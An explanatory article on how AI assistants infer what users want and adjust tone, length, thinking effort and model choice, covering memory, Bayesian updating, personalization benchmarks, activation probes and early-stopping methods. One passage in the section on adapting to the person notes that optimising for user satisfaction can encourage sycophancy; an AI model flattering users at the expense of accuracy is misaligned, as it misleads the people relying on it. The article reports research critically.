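# AI models that infer what a user needs and adjust their own settings

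## What is adjusted, from what evidence, and how fast

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can vary how long they spend on a question, from a second to several minutes, and how long, warm or technical their answer is. Users can often choose these settings themselves. Increasingly, the assistant also chooses for them, message by message, from evidence about what the task requires and what the user seems to want. Engineers call adjusting the manner of a reply personalization, and adjusting the effort behind it routing or adaptive thinking, but all of these share the same few components.

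### How a language model produces a reply

Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text that can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters, and UVA RC's *Terminology*, a guide from the University of Virginia's computing service, equates 100 tokens with about 75 words. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining on a huge body of text teaches the model to predict, and further training, some of it on people's rankings of rival answers, teaches it to follow instructions. After that, the weights stay the same until the company trains the model again.

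Anything else the model can use has to be in its context window, the text available to it while it writes. For current Claude models, the window holds up to a million tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation, that has to cover the conversation so far, any documents and tool results, and the answer being written. It also covers the system prompt, instructions that the company or an app's developer writes and the user normally never sees. The model keeps no separate memory of the conversation. The app sends the entire window again with each new message, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains.

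Many current models can also reason before they answer, writing out their working, trying approaches and checking them. The amount of reasoning they do is the thinking level, which companies also call reasoning effort. More reasoning tends to help on hard problems, but it also costs more. Developers pay for reasoning tokens at the output rate, which is higher than the input rate, even when the text stays hidden. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40.

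According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Vercel, a company that passes requests on to many firms' models, gives a speed of 47 tokens a second in its listing *GPT-6 Astra*. At those rates, 300 reasoning tokens take about six seconds and cost a cent and a half, while 20,000 take seven minutes and cost a dollar. Even short replies can consist mostly of reasoning. In a sample bill from Anthropic's documentation, 312 of 348 output tokens were used for thinking. An assistant that reasoned at full length about every message, even a simple "thanks", would be slow and expensive to run, so it needs some way of deciding when reasoning is worthwhile.

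### Settings and signals

A setting is anything about a reply that can vary while the question stays the same. Two examples are the thinking level and which model answers, since companies run large, slow models alongside small, fast ones. The others are tone, length, layout, level of detail and amount of jargon. ChatGPT offers some of these as menus. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, each with the options More, Default and Less, and specifies that turning warmth down should not change a reply's length or completeness.

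Settings cannot always be adjusted independently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tuned a workplace assistant's instructions to make its replies shorter, plainer or more technical on demand. The replies matched the requested length every time, but matched the requested readability and level of jargon only about three times in four. The researchers suspect that it is hard to add jargon and lower readability when a reply must also be short.

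A developer or program usually sets the thinking level and choice of model as parameters alongside the text. Tone and detail are mostly set through written instructions. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* has developers write the style they want into the system prompt, and the model then follows it with varying success.

A signal is evidence about what a user wants. Explicit signals are those the user states, such as "think hard about this", "shorter, please", or a choice from a menu. A thumbs-up is also explicit, but it doesn't specify what the user liked. Implicit signals come from wording or behaviour, such as a terse message, a technical term used correctly, a question asked again in different words, or a switch to another model mid-conversation.

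Users often give implicit feedback in their follow-up messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) marked every user message after the first that reacted to the previous answer in 109 logged conversations. They sorted the unfavourable reactions into four kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, and praise was rare. The share is probably lower in chat at large, because most of these conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples. The scarcity of praise is a bigger problem for anyone building a system that adjusts to its users, because satisfied users and users who have given up may both move on without comment.

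### The cycle

Put together, the parts form a cycle of five steps.

1. **Signal.** The user sends a message, which arrives with whatever earlier messages and stored notes are in the context window.
2. **Estimate.** The system forms a guess about what the task needs and what the user wants. The guess may be an explicit label such as "novice", or it may never exist apart from the model's own processing.
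3. **Setting.** A written rule or a learned tendency turns the guess into a thinking level, a length, a tone.
4. **Reply.** The model writes its answer under those settings.
5. **Reaction.** The user thanks, complains, rephrases, switches model or leaves.

The cycle is a feedback loop because each setting affects how the user reacts, and that reaction is the signal that determines the next setting.

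Suppose two people paste the same error message from the same Python program and type "fix this error". One started programming last week, and the other has been programming for fifteen years. A system with only this message would have to treat them alike. But the beginner may have asked ten minutes ago what a variable is, and a stored note may record that the expert maintains a large software library. From this evidence, the system estimates that the first user needs to understand the message and the second needs only the faulty line. It gives the beginner an explanation, corrected code and steps for running it, and gives the expert a two-line patch.

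The expert writes "thanks" and leaves, while the beginner pastes a second error message with no comment. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the feedback contained in developers' prompts, labels a new error on its own as impossible to judge, but counts it as dissatisfaction if the assistant's last suggestion caused it. So the system can't learn anything from the beginner's second message until it works out whether its own fix caused the new error.

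The estimate can be wrong even when the user writes more than three words. For *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) collected 1,270 questions from 40 people, mostly university students, who rated their own expertise on each question. One self-rated expert asked a chatbot to "tell me everything that you know" about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. A model given only the text labelled the writer a novice, on the grounds that people who ask for everything tend to know little. A model also given a record of the typing, which showed that the writer had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, labelled the writer an expert. On a chemistry question, a model given only the typing record overestimated a beginner who happened to type fluently. Park and colleagues picked both cases to show why the two kinds of evidence work better together, so the cases are weak evidence of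 how common such errors are.

A correct estimate of a user's expertise can still lead to the wrong setting. Li and colleagues had people use an assistant during timed ten-minute exams. It gave novices simple, step-by-step detail and experts succinct, technical answers. Participants found the adapted assistant more helpful overall, but non-experts did not always benefit from their fuller answers under time pressure. A plausible explanation is that beginners with a deadline want the short answers given to experts, though the analysis covers only 13 people, too few to settle much.

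### The question and the person

In the invented case, both users pasted the same error, so it was equally hard to fix and the thinking level could be the same for both, but the amount of explanation depended on who was asking. A model adjusts to the question by estimating how hard the task is, and to the person by estimating what they want from the answer.

Adjustments to the task and adjustments to the person are tested differently. When a question has a right answer, an engineer can run it at a low and a high thinking level and see whether the extra reasoning changed the result. There is no right answer to check against for how much warmth a user wants, so the usual measure is whether the user was pleased. Users can be pleased by a bad answer, so this measure can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Adjusting to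 the person also requires drawing conclusions about the user, some of which are private, while judging the difficulty of a Python error does not.

Deployed systems use evidence about both the question and the person. OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5, a separate component that chooses which model will answer. It lists the router's inputs as "conversation type, complexity, tool needs, and explicit intent"; the first three are largely about the question and the last is about the person. Claude's adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether to reason first, depends mainly on the complexity of the request, but a user can get more reasoning by adding "Please think hard before responding."

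Expertise falls between the two. Participants in Park and colleagues' study revised their self-ratings within a single session, raising them as a topic grew familiar and lowering them when they met a concept they did not know. Li and colleagues kept a separate level for each area of the product, because a user can easily be an expert in one area and a novice in another. Expertise depends on the question, so a system that stores it as a fact about the person will sometimes be wrong.

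### Three time scales

Within one conversation, a model can adjust after a single message. If a user writes "shorter, please", the next reply is shorter because the request is now in the context window. The request also affects later replies because the app sends it again each time. The model's weights do not change. In a very long conversation, the app may replace older text with a summary, which can omit a preference the user mentioned only once. Otherwise, the adjustment lasts until the conversation ends.

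Memory carries adjustments from one conversation to the next. The system stores facts or summaries from earlier conversations and later gives them to the model. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the app inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, as well as past chats, depending on the user's plan and region.

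Stored notes cause problems that mostly don't arise within a single conversation. They can go out of date, and OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which needs revising once that day has passed. Notes can also conflict with settings the user chose by hand. A user who selects ChatGPT's "Friendly" personality may find it muted, because a saved preference for serious, professional replies can override it, according to OpenAI's help pages. Memory, too, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model receives the notes as text, so one set of weights can serve many users with different notes.

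Training changes a model's weights and works across all users. A company trains the model on reactions from many conversations and then releases the result, which may change replies for everyone, including people who never reacted to anything. The GPT-5 router learns this way from users' switches between models, among other evidence, though the weights that change are the router's own. For any one user, training is the slowest of the three routes, because a single complaint is a tiny part of the data. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, which is separate from the memory settings.

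Users can't easily tell these three kinds of adjustment apart. If replies become shorter, the cause may be something the user typed five minutes ago, a note from last month, or a new version of the model.

### Memory and user inference

Suppose a woman named Alice asks ChatGPT to help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, use this case to separate two things that people often run together. That Alice asked for help with a sick-leave email is a fact from the conversation, and a system that stores it has a memory. Alice has said nothing about her role at work, how she gets on with her manager, or what her health is like in general, yet a model that knows how workplaces and emails usually go can make a plausible guess at all three. Those guesses are user inferences, conclusions about a user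 that the user did not state. (Engineers also use "inference" for the plain running of a trained model, which is a different matter.)

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that extracts facts from people's own ChatGPT histories and then draws conclusions from those facts. In their example, a woman who is off sick says she can still send some client work that evening. The tool records this, then proposes with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while ill. The recorded fact can be checked against her messages, but the conversation doesn't show whether the conclusion is right.

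A tool can draw strange, mistaken conclusions from words that really are in a user's history. One participant had pasted in an advertisement for a job they were applying for, and the tool took a detail of the advertisement for a fact about them. Another had asked for something once, and the tool recorded it as a habit.

A system's user model is everything it holds about a user that shapes its replies, including both facts and conclusions. Products do not always keep the two separate. The older form of ChatGPT memory kept a more explicit list of items, while the newer form continually updates a broad summary of the user's context, and a summary can easily turn a fact into a conclusion. For example, a user who has asked about Python three times might be recorded as learning Python, which would be wrong if the user teaches it. An inference can also affect a reply without being stored. A model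 can infer from a single message that the writer is a beginner and simplify its answer, leaving no entry in memory for the user to find or correct.

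## Estimating what a user wants from what they write

A terse message is weak evidence that its writer wants a terse answer. The writer may be in a hurry, typing on a phone, or asking a question that takes only a few words. A system can still use the message to adjust its estimate of the probability that the writer wants a terse answer, and Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the adjustment.

### Bayes' rule and the terse message

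Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of an assistant's users want short answers. Of those users, 60% send a terse first message, compared with 30% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 180 of the 300 who want short answers write tersely, as do 210 of the other 700. So 180 of the 390 terse messages, or 46%, come from people who want short answers. A terse first message should therefore raise the system's estimate that a user wants short answers from 30% to 46%, so the user is still slightly more likely to want a full-length answer.

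Repeated evidence is easier to follow as odds. The odds that a user wants short answers start at 3 to 7. Users who want short answers are twice as likely as other users to send a terse message, so each terse message doubles the odds, to 6 to 7 after the first, 12 to 7 after the second and 24 to 7 after the third, which is a probability of 77%. Users who want short answers send a longer message 40% of the time and other users 70%, so a longer message multiplies the odds by four-sevenths, which lowers the probability from 77% to 66%.

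The starting figure also matters, and it varies a lot between settings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to summarize the preferences of 5,000 people from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 36% preferred concise answers, 50% preferred expansive ones, and the rest showed no clear preference. Starting from 36%, one terse message raises the estimate to 53%, which is enough to change the decision. Preferences on tone were far more lopsided, with 84.5% preferring serious replies and 4.9% casual ones. A jokey message that the casual group was twice as likely to send would raise that 4.9% only to about 9%. The model inferred all these preferences from people's chats, without anyone asking the users.

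The rise to 77% assumes that the three messages are independent, meaning that among users with the same preference, one terse message doesn't make the next more likely to be terse. That assumption fails if some users type all their messages on a phone, where people tend to write tersely. Suppose a quarter of the users in each group are on phones, where 90% of messages are terse whatever answers the user wants. To keep the overall rates at 60% and 30%, the rates on a keyboard must be 50% and 10%. The first terse message still gives an estimate of 46%, but the second and third now lower it.

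| Terse messages in a row | Estimate if the messages were independent | Correct estimate if all come from one device |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 63% | 44% |
| 3 | 77% | 39% |

After three terse messages, there is an 86% chance that the user is on a phone, which would explain the terseness even if the user has no preference for short answers. A system that treats the messages as three independent pieces of evidence would put the probability of that preference at 77%, when it should be 39%. If the app told the system that the user was on a phone, the estimate would stay at 30% however many terse messages arrived. A deadline or a bad mood can also make several messages terse, and an app usually can't detect either.

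### Whether language models update correctly

Any estimate a chatbot forms of what a user wants is a by-product of predicting text, not an explicit calculation of odds, so researchers test it on small problems for which they can calculate the right answer. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), an assistant sees which of three flights a user prefers in each round and has to work out the fixed preference behind the choices. The paper separately compares the assistant's recommendations and its beliefs about the user with those of an exact Bayesian assistant. An assistant could pick the right flight while being wrong about whether the user cares about price or stops, and it would then fail on the next set of flights.

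Larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely, according to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which tested models that had only been pretrained. But they still don't follow it closely enough to rely on. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate the rule when they update on evidence in the context window, across several kinds of problem, though it also concluded that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates.

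Models can adjust their estimates of a user too little or too much. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models a new user's film ratings, with titles and genres removed, and asked which of several types the user belonged to. As ratings accumulated, larger models assigned increasing probability to the right type, but stayed below the probability given by Bayes' rule. In the benchmark's tests of updating, small models moved too little, while large ones could overshoot when the evidence was skewed. The phone example also involves overshooting, but there the cause is counting linked evidence several times. The models also did not reliably use the user's type to predict the next rating, even when they were told the type.

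### How working systems form the estimate

The simplest method is to leave everything in the context window and let the model adjust as it writes. This requires nothing extra, and the model can pick up hints, including ones about politics or health, that no engineer thought to list. But the estimate is never written down, so nobody can check it. Asking the model for its estimate doesn't fully solve this. *BED-LLM* (2025), which presents a method for choosing informative questions, found that when a model is simply given the earlier questions and answers in its context and asked for the user's preference, its estimates often contradict those answers.

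A developer can add a step that makes the model infer the user's purpose before it replies. *AURA* (2026) tested this on 100 questions whose literal wording hides what the asker needs. For example, someone who asks where an item is may need to know whether it is available. An assistant that answered literally scored 0.22 out of 1 for covering the hidden need. One that could look things up scored 0.73 without the added step and 0.80 with it, so most of the improvement came from not answering literally. The step also depended heavily on worked examples in its prompt. In a smaller test, removing them cut its advantage to 0.035, which could easily be chance.

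Another method has a model write the preferences down. Jin and colleagues prompt a model to condense a user's past conversations into a short plain-language persona, which then goes into the context when the model answers that user. A reader can check and correct the persona, but a short summary can hide variation. Some of the WildChat users wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and quick takeaways in everyday advice, so "prefers detailed answers" would be wrong when they asked for everyday advice. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a prompt that has the model label each earlier conversation "Apply" or "Suppress" before answering, depending on whether the preference it reveals suits the current request.

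Systems with a long history usually can't reread all of it for every message, so they turn conversations into records as the messages arrive. Among open-source memory systems, Mem0 extracts single facts, while Zep builds a graph of facts with their dates. When a new message comes in, the system retrieves the records that look relevant and gives them to the model. This adds ways to misjudge what a user wants, because the system may never have recorded a useful hint, may fail to find it, or may find it and miss what it implies.

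### Preferences that users imply but never state

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested for these failures separately. They wrote each of 1,000 preferences, belonging to 50 invented users, into chat histories in three ways. In the first, a user with a pollen allergy might say outright that they get hay fever every spring. In the second, the user asks for help polishing an email that mentions sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. In the third, the user describes watery eyes on windy days near blossom and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy, without using the word "allergy". The researchers then asked sixteen systems a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and in a separate session gave them a task where the allergy matters, such as planning a spring picnic.

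Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole history, answered 99% of the direct questions correctly when the user had stated the preference, 80% when it had to be inferred, and 49% when it was a passing detail in some other task. The conversations that required inference stayed on the relevant subject, while the passing details came up in unrelated tasks, such as writing an email. Users reveal a great deal this way, so the weakness probably matters more in practice than the 80% score suggests.

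Even the best system acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall, and health preferences had the lowest rate of use. To find out why, Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which Mem0 answered the recall question correctly but failed the task. Giving the model the right passage of conversation fixed 31% of them. Another 53% needed a plain statement of the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", and 16% failed even then. The most common fault was therefore failing to infer the preference from a passage the model had been given. Mem0 ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably make this mistake less often.

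Those users were invented, but *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 42 real people. They logged their meals, work, shopping and leisure for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about preferences they had not stated in the logs. The researchers added synthetic events to each log, which make up about half of the total, and had 54 models predict the answers. With no information about the person, the models averaged 35% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The full log raised the average to 47%, and a written profile of the person added another 3.5 points.

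Zhang and colleagues conclude that observed behaviour is more informative about people than an explicit profile. But their test always adds the behaviour log first, so it measures only what the profile adds to the log. A fair comparison would also test the profile alone.

The best score from the log alone was 55%. The highest score under any condition was 73.2%, from GPT-6 Astra when it had the log, the profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's own survey answers. A deployed assistant would have nothing like that summary. The questions are also more about everyday life than about the style of a reply, and three-quarters of the participants lived in the United States.

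Training a model for this task can matter more than its size. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion weights, small by current standards, scored 62.9% on implied preferences in histories of 32,000 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%. A longer history contains more evidence about the user, but that evidence is harder to find among the extra text. With 128,000 tokens of history, the scores fell to 51.9% and 41.4%.

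### LikeBench: does the estimate improve with acquaintance?

A multiple-choice test can't show whether a user would enjoy talking to the model. In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with 50 simulated users, each described by a detailed personality and a conversational style, including directness, formality and preferred length. Five models each talked to every user for ten sessions of five turns, without seeing these descriptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the users and, after each reply, scored it from 1 to 5 on seven measures, including emotional tone, formality, length, humour and how well the explanation suited the user's knowledge.

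GPT-5 had the highest average score at 3.94, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 3.83, and Qwen3 235B had the lowest at 2.87. GPT-5 scored 4.40 for matching the user's knowledge. Its clearest weakness was length, where it scored 3.49 compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 3.95, because it tended to write long, thorough answers even for users who wanted brief ones.

Scores rose over the first three sessions with the same user, then fell for all five models up to the sixth, as the conversations became noisier and more emotionally demanding. GPT-5's scores recovered afterwards but were flat overall across the ten sessions, while the other four models' scores drifted slightly downwards. Because the later sessions were designed to be harder, a model may have learned something about the user even if its scores stayed flat.

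Remembering more about a user did not make a model more likable. Qwen3 listed 43 facts per user with 93% accuracy and DeepSeek R1 listed only 17 with 86%, yet DeepSeek R1 scored 28% higher for likability. The best models improved slightly when they wrote a short profile of the user's preferences and updated it after every turn. GPT-5's score rose from 3.94 to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, but the other three models did not improve.

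Rahman and colleagues also report that 98% of GPT-5's conclusions about unstated preferences in LikeBench were correct, far above the 55% on JARVIS-Bench. The two figures aren't directly comparable because GPT-5 chose which conclusions to list in LikeBench and included only those it was confident about, while every model in JARVIS-Bench was asked the same 100 questions, whether or not the log contained a clear hint. A cautious system can therefore miss most of what the user wants even when nearly all its conclusions are correct.

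All of these scores come from a model simulating a person, and the human check covered five of the 50 profiles. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is outdated, but the design is still useful.

### HorizonBench: preferences that change

Both the flight problem and LikeBench hold the user's preferences fixed. When a preference is fixed, old evidence is as good as new, so a system should accumulate it. Real preferences change, and people don't always say so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on wants direct frameworks. If she then asks whether being respected matters more than being liked, an assistant that replies with probing questions has correctly remembered her old preference but missed that it changed.

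Nobody can tell from real chat logs exactly when a preference changed, so the researchers simulated users instead. A program first sets each user's preferences and the life events that change them, and language models then write six months of conversation to fit, averaging about 163,000 tokens. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, although later conversations may express it. At the end, the tested model picks which of five replies suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users.

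Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main test, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history, about 9% of the candidates. A looser filter raised average accuracy by 12 points. The scores therefore apply to hard cases, and an assistant in ordinary use would do better.

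When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. The bias is real, since all 25 models showed it, but it is modest on the full benchmark. Accuracy on changed preferences was only 2.7 percentage points lower than on unchanged ones, which the models also mostly got wrong. The outdated preference accounted for 48% of errors in a separate set of shorter histories, in which the user had expressed the tested preference within the previous two weeks.

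Li, Paranjape and colleagues then gave two 2026 models 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra got 28.5% right and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Cutting the history to the relevant conversations, about 5,000 tokens, did not improve the scores, which were 27% and 58%. This suggests that the difficulty was not in finding the evidence. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could follow a change when it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the event.

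People made that inference fairly well. A majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions after seeing the old preference and the conversation about the event. Their task was easier because they chose among short descriptions of preferences and had very little to read.

Two kinds of memory tool, keyword search and note-taking, didn't close the gap. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42% when a standard keyword search chose which ten messages it saw. A question about how to discuss leadership shares few words with a message about a new job, and the search found the decisive conversation slightly less often than random selection would have. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were told to record changed preferences as they read the relevant conversations, but they scored only 21.5% and 42% when they answered from their notes.

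An assistant shouldn't discard what it knows about a user after every piece of news. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events shifted several related preferences by a large amount. A preference usually survives any one event, so a new job is a reason for the assistant to be less confident in its old estimate, and perhaps to ask the user.

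### Do models hold a picture of the user?

All these tests measure the estimate by what the model writes. Researchers have also looked for the estimate in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the user's age group, from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact.

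In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues used probes to estimate a user's age, gender, level of education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations. They tested Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, on role-played conversations with users who varied in these attributes. The probes identified the four attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy. The researchers trained a second set of probes for steering, which means altering the activations while the model runs. Shifting the activations towards a different attribute changed the replies, as if the model were talking to a different user.

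Chen and colleagues then turned the probes into a dashboard beside the chat window. It displayed the model's apparent picture of the user, updated it during the conversation, and let the user change it and see how the answers changed. Participants in a user study valued seeing this picture. It helped them expose biased behaviour, and they felt more in control. No other work covered here has shown users a reading from inside the model and let them correct it.

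In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg questioned what the probe scores had shown. Garg trained a simple classifier on counts of short text sequences in the conversations, without using activations. It predicted the same attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, and every probe that read the attributes scored within the classifier's margin of error. The user's messages alone were enough to predict the attributes, probably because the role-played users had been written to reveal them, so anything that processed the text could pick them up. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of its success came from the phrasing of a particular set of conversations.

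The reanalysis removes one argument that the model forms an internal picture of the user. Probes would be expected to score high on these conversations whether or not the model had worked anything out about the user, so Garg says that the scores "can neither establish nor rule out" such a picture. The steering result is a separate argument, because the performance of a text-only classifier can't explain why altering the activations changes the replies. The dashboard study is still evidence of what people do with such a display, though the display's accuracy is now less certain.

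A better test would use cases where wording gives a simple classifier no help. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on invented users who stated their gender, race and class, then applied them to users who gave only a name or an occupation. A classifier that counted words in sentences like "I'm a woman" would learn nothing about job titles. Yet the gender that the probes read from Qwen3 14B for each occupation had a correlation of 0.87 with the real share of women in that job, so the association must come from the model itself. The probes may still be detecting an association with the job title more than a representation of the user, although the training examples included neighbours with different traits so that the probes would learn to tell the user apart from others.

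In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested probes trained on sentences that state a user's traits. The probes scored 0.98 or more on similar sentences but about 0.4 on ordinary WildChat conversations. People seldom mention their age or income in such conversations, so high scores on stated traits are weak evidence that a probe will work in normal use.

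In their own method, a model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The method then compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserts them into a second copy of the model that isn't given the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Probes on those 128 numbers scored about 0.67 on natural conversations. The method is trained to reproduce the model's answers about the user, whether or not they are correct. Garg's objection could apply here too, since a classifier trained on the text might predict those answers equally well.

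Rewriting the numbers gives stronger evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing them towards another value changed 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 13% for a random push of the same size. The model's ordinary replies could change too, such as which film it recommended. But a model that guesses a user's age when asked may not have estimated it while fixing their code. The edits were also imprecise. Changing one attribute altered 37% of the answers about the others, so a user who corrected a wrong guess about their gender might unknowingly change the model's estimate of their education.

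## Methods for deciding how long to think

How long a model should think depends on how much the extra thinking would improve the answer and how much the user minds waiting. Researchers have developed many ways to estimate the improvement, but have rarely studied how much users mind the wait.

### The decision rule

Thinking longer is worthwhile only if the increase in the chance of a right answer, multiplied by the value of a right answer to the user, exceeds the downside of waiting. This rule comes from rational metareasoning, Russell and Wefald's 1991 theory of when an agent should stop computing and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the theory by defining the value of a computation as its expected benefit minus the resources it uses, usually time or energy, and having the model stop when no further computation has a positive value.

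Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time without thinking and 90% of the time with 18 seconds of thinking. The value of a right answer can be measured as the number of seconds a user would wait to get one instead of a wrong answer. Thinking raises the chance of a right answer by 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if that value is more than 18 ÷ 0.2 = 90 seconds.

If a wrong answer would lose a user ten minutes, thinking saves an average of 0.2 × 600 = 120 seconds and takes 18. If another user typed the same question but would spot a mistake and ask again within 30 seconds, thinking saves only 6 seconds and still takes 18, so only the first user needs the model to think. The same could be true of the beginner and the expert who pasted the same Python error, if only the expert would notice a bad fix.

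The rule also applies to each extra stretch of thinking. Suppose the first 6 seconds raise accuracy to 85% and the next 12 raise it to 90%. The first stretch is worthwhile for anyone who values a right answer at more than 40 seconds, but the second is worthwhile only above 240. A user who values it at 100 seconds should get 6 seconds of thinking, although 18 would still be better than none.

A model can't easily infer from users' behaviour how much a delay matters to them. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that people used a chatbot similarly even when replies took 20 seconds. Some didn't report noticing the wait, and some attributed it to the AI "thinking". A smaller group changed their approach to avoid repeated exchanges.

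The benefit of thinking can also depend on how long it takes. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 make decisions about simulated laboratory samples, for which they could calculate the best choice exactly. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, and accepting a bad one lost 1 point. Without a deadline, thinking cut the model's average loss from poor decisions from 0.268 to 0.057, mostly because it more often correctly identified when no time was left for another measurement. Higher effort settings added delay without a detectable further gain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 decided well without thinking, and thinking did not detectably improve its decisions.

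In another test, the system rejected the sample if Haiku's answer took longer than 2.1 seconds. Among answers produced with thinking, those that missed this deadline were worth about five times as much as those that met it, because the model tended to think longest about the cases where its answer mattered most. Multiplying the share of answers that arrived on time by the average value of an answer predicted about twice the benefit that thinking delivered. A developer who applies the decision rule using averages can overestimate the benefit in the same way.

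According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the length of the reasoning matters mainly on questions that the model sometimes gets right. It makes almost no difference on easy questions, which the model still gets right, or on the hardest, which it still gets wrong. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked when the reasoning was about as long as it usually is in the model's correct attempts, or slightly shorter. The decision rule therefore favours little thinking on both the easiest and the hardest questions. A method that allots more thinking to harder questions will waste effort on the hardest ones.

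### Stopping once the answer is settled

Reasoning models often reach the right answer and then keep checking it. Early-stopping methods let the model start reasoning, then test at intervals whether it has done enough. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He et al., 2025) describes several such tests. Dynasor-CoT interrupts the model at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, makes it give an answer, and ends the reasoning once successive answers agree. When the model writes a word such as "wait", which often marks a change of direction, DEER prompts it for a trial answer. DEER then averages the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of that answer, and ends the reasoning if the average exceeds a threshold. A third method uses a probe trained on the model's activations to predict whether the current answer is right.

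*Think or Not?* (2025) uses entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible answers. The model stops thinking when the entropy is low enough. On two mathematics benchmarks, this cut token use by 59% and slightly raised accuracy.

However, if a model is confident but wrong, stopping early removes its chance to find the mistake. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DEER on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, DEER saved 31% of tokens and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition with 30 problems, it saved 41% of tokens, but accuracy fell from 83.3% to 66.7%.

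Tu and colleagues' own method makes further checking less likely instead of ending the reasoning. They ran a model on 600 mathematics problems and, at the end of each paragraph of reasoning, recorded the model's activations and how many reasoning tokens remained. They then fitted a linear formula that uses the activations to predict the remaining length on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, and treated this prediction as the difficulty of the remaining work.

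When the model works on a new question, the formula gives a fresh estimate after each paragraph. If the estimate is low, the method reduces the probability of words that begin another round of checking, such as "wait". If it is high, the method barely changes their probability. The model's weights don't change.

DyCon saved 4% to 41% of tokens across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The changing estimate was essential. When Tu and colleagues suppressed the same words by a fixed amount, a model with 7 billion weights fell from 50% to 33% on AIME 2024. The formula also worked outside mathematics without being refitted. On graduate-level science questions, the same model used 29% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47%. Programming results were more mixed, and two of the four models lost up to a point of accuracy.

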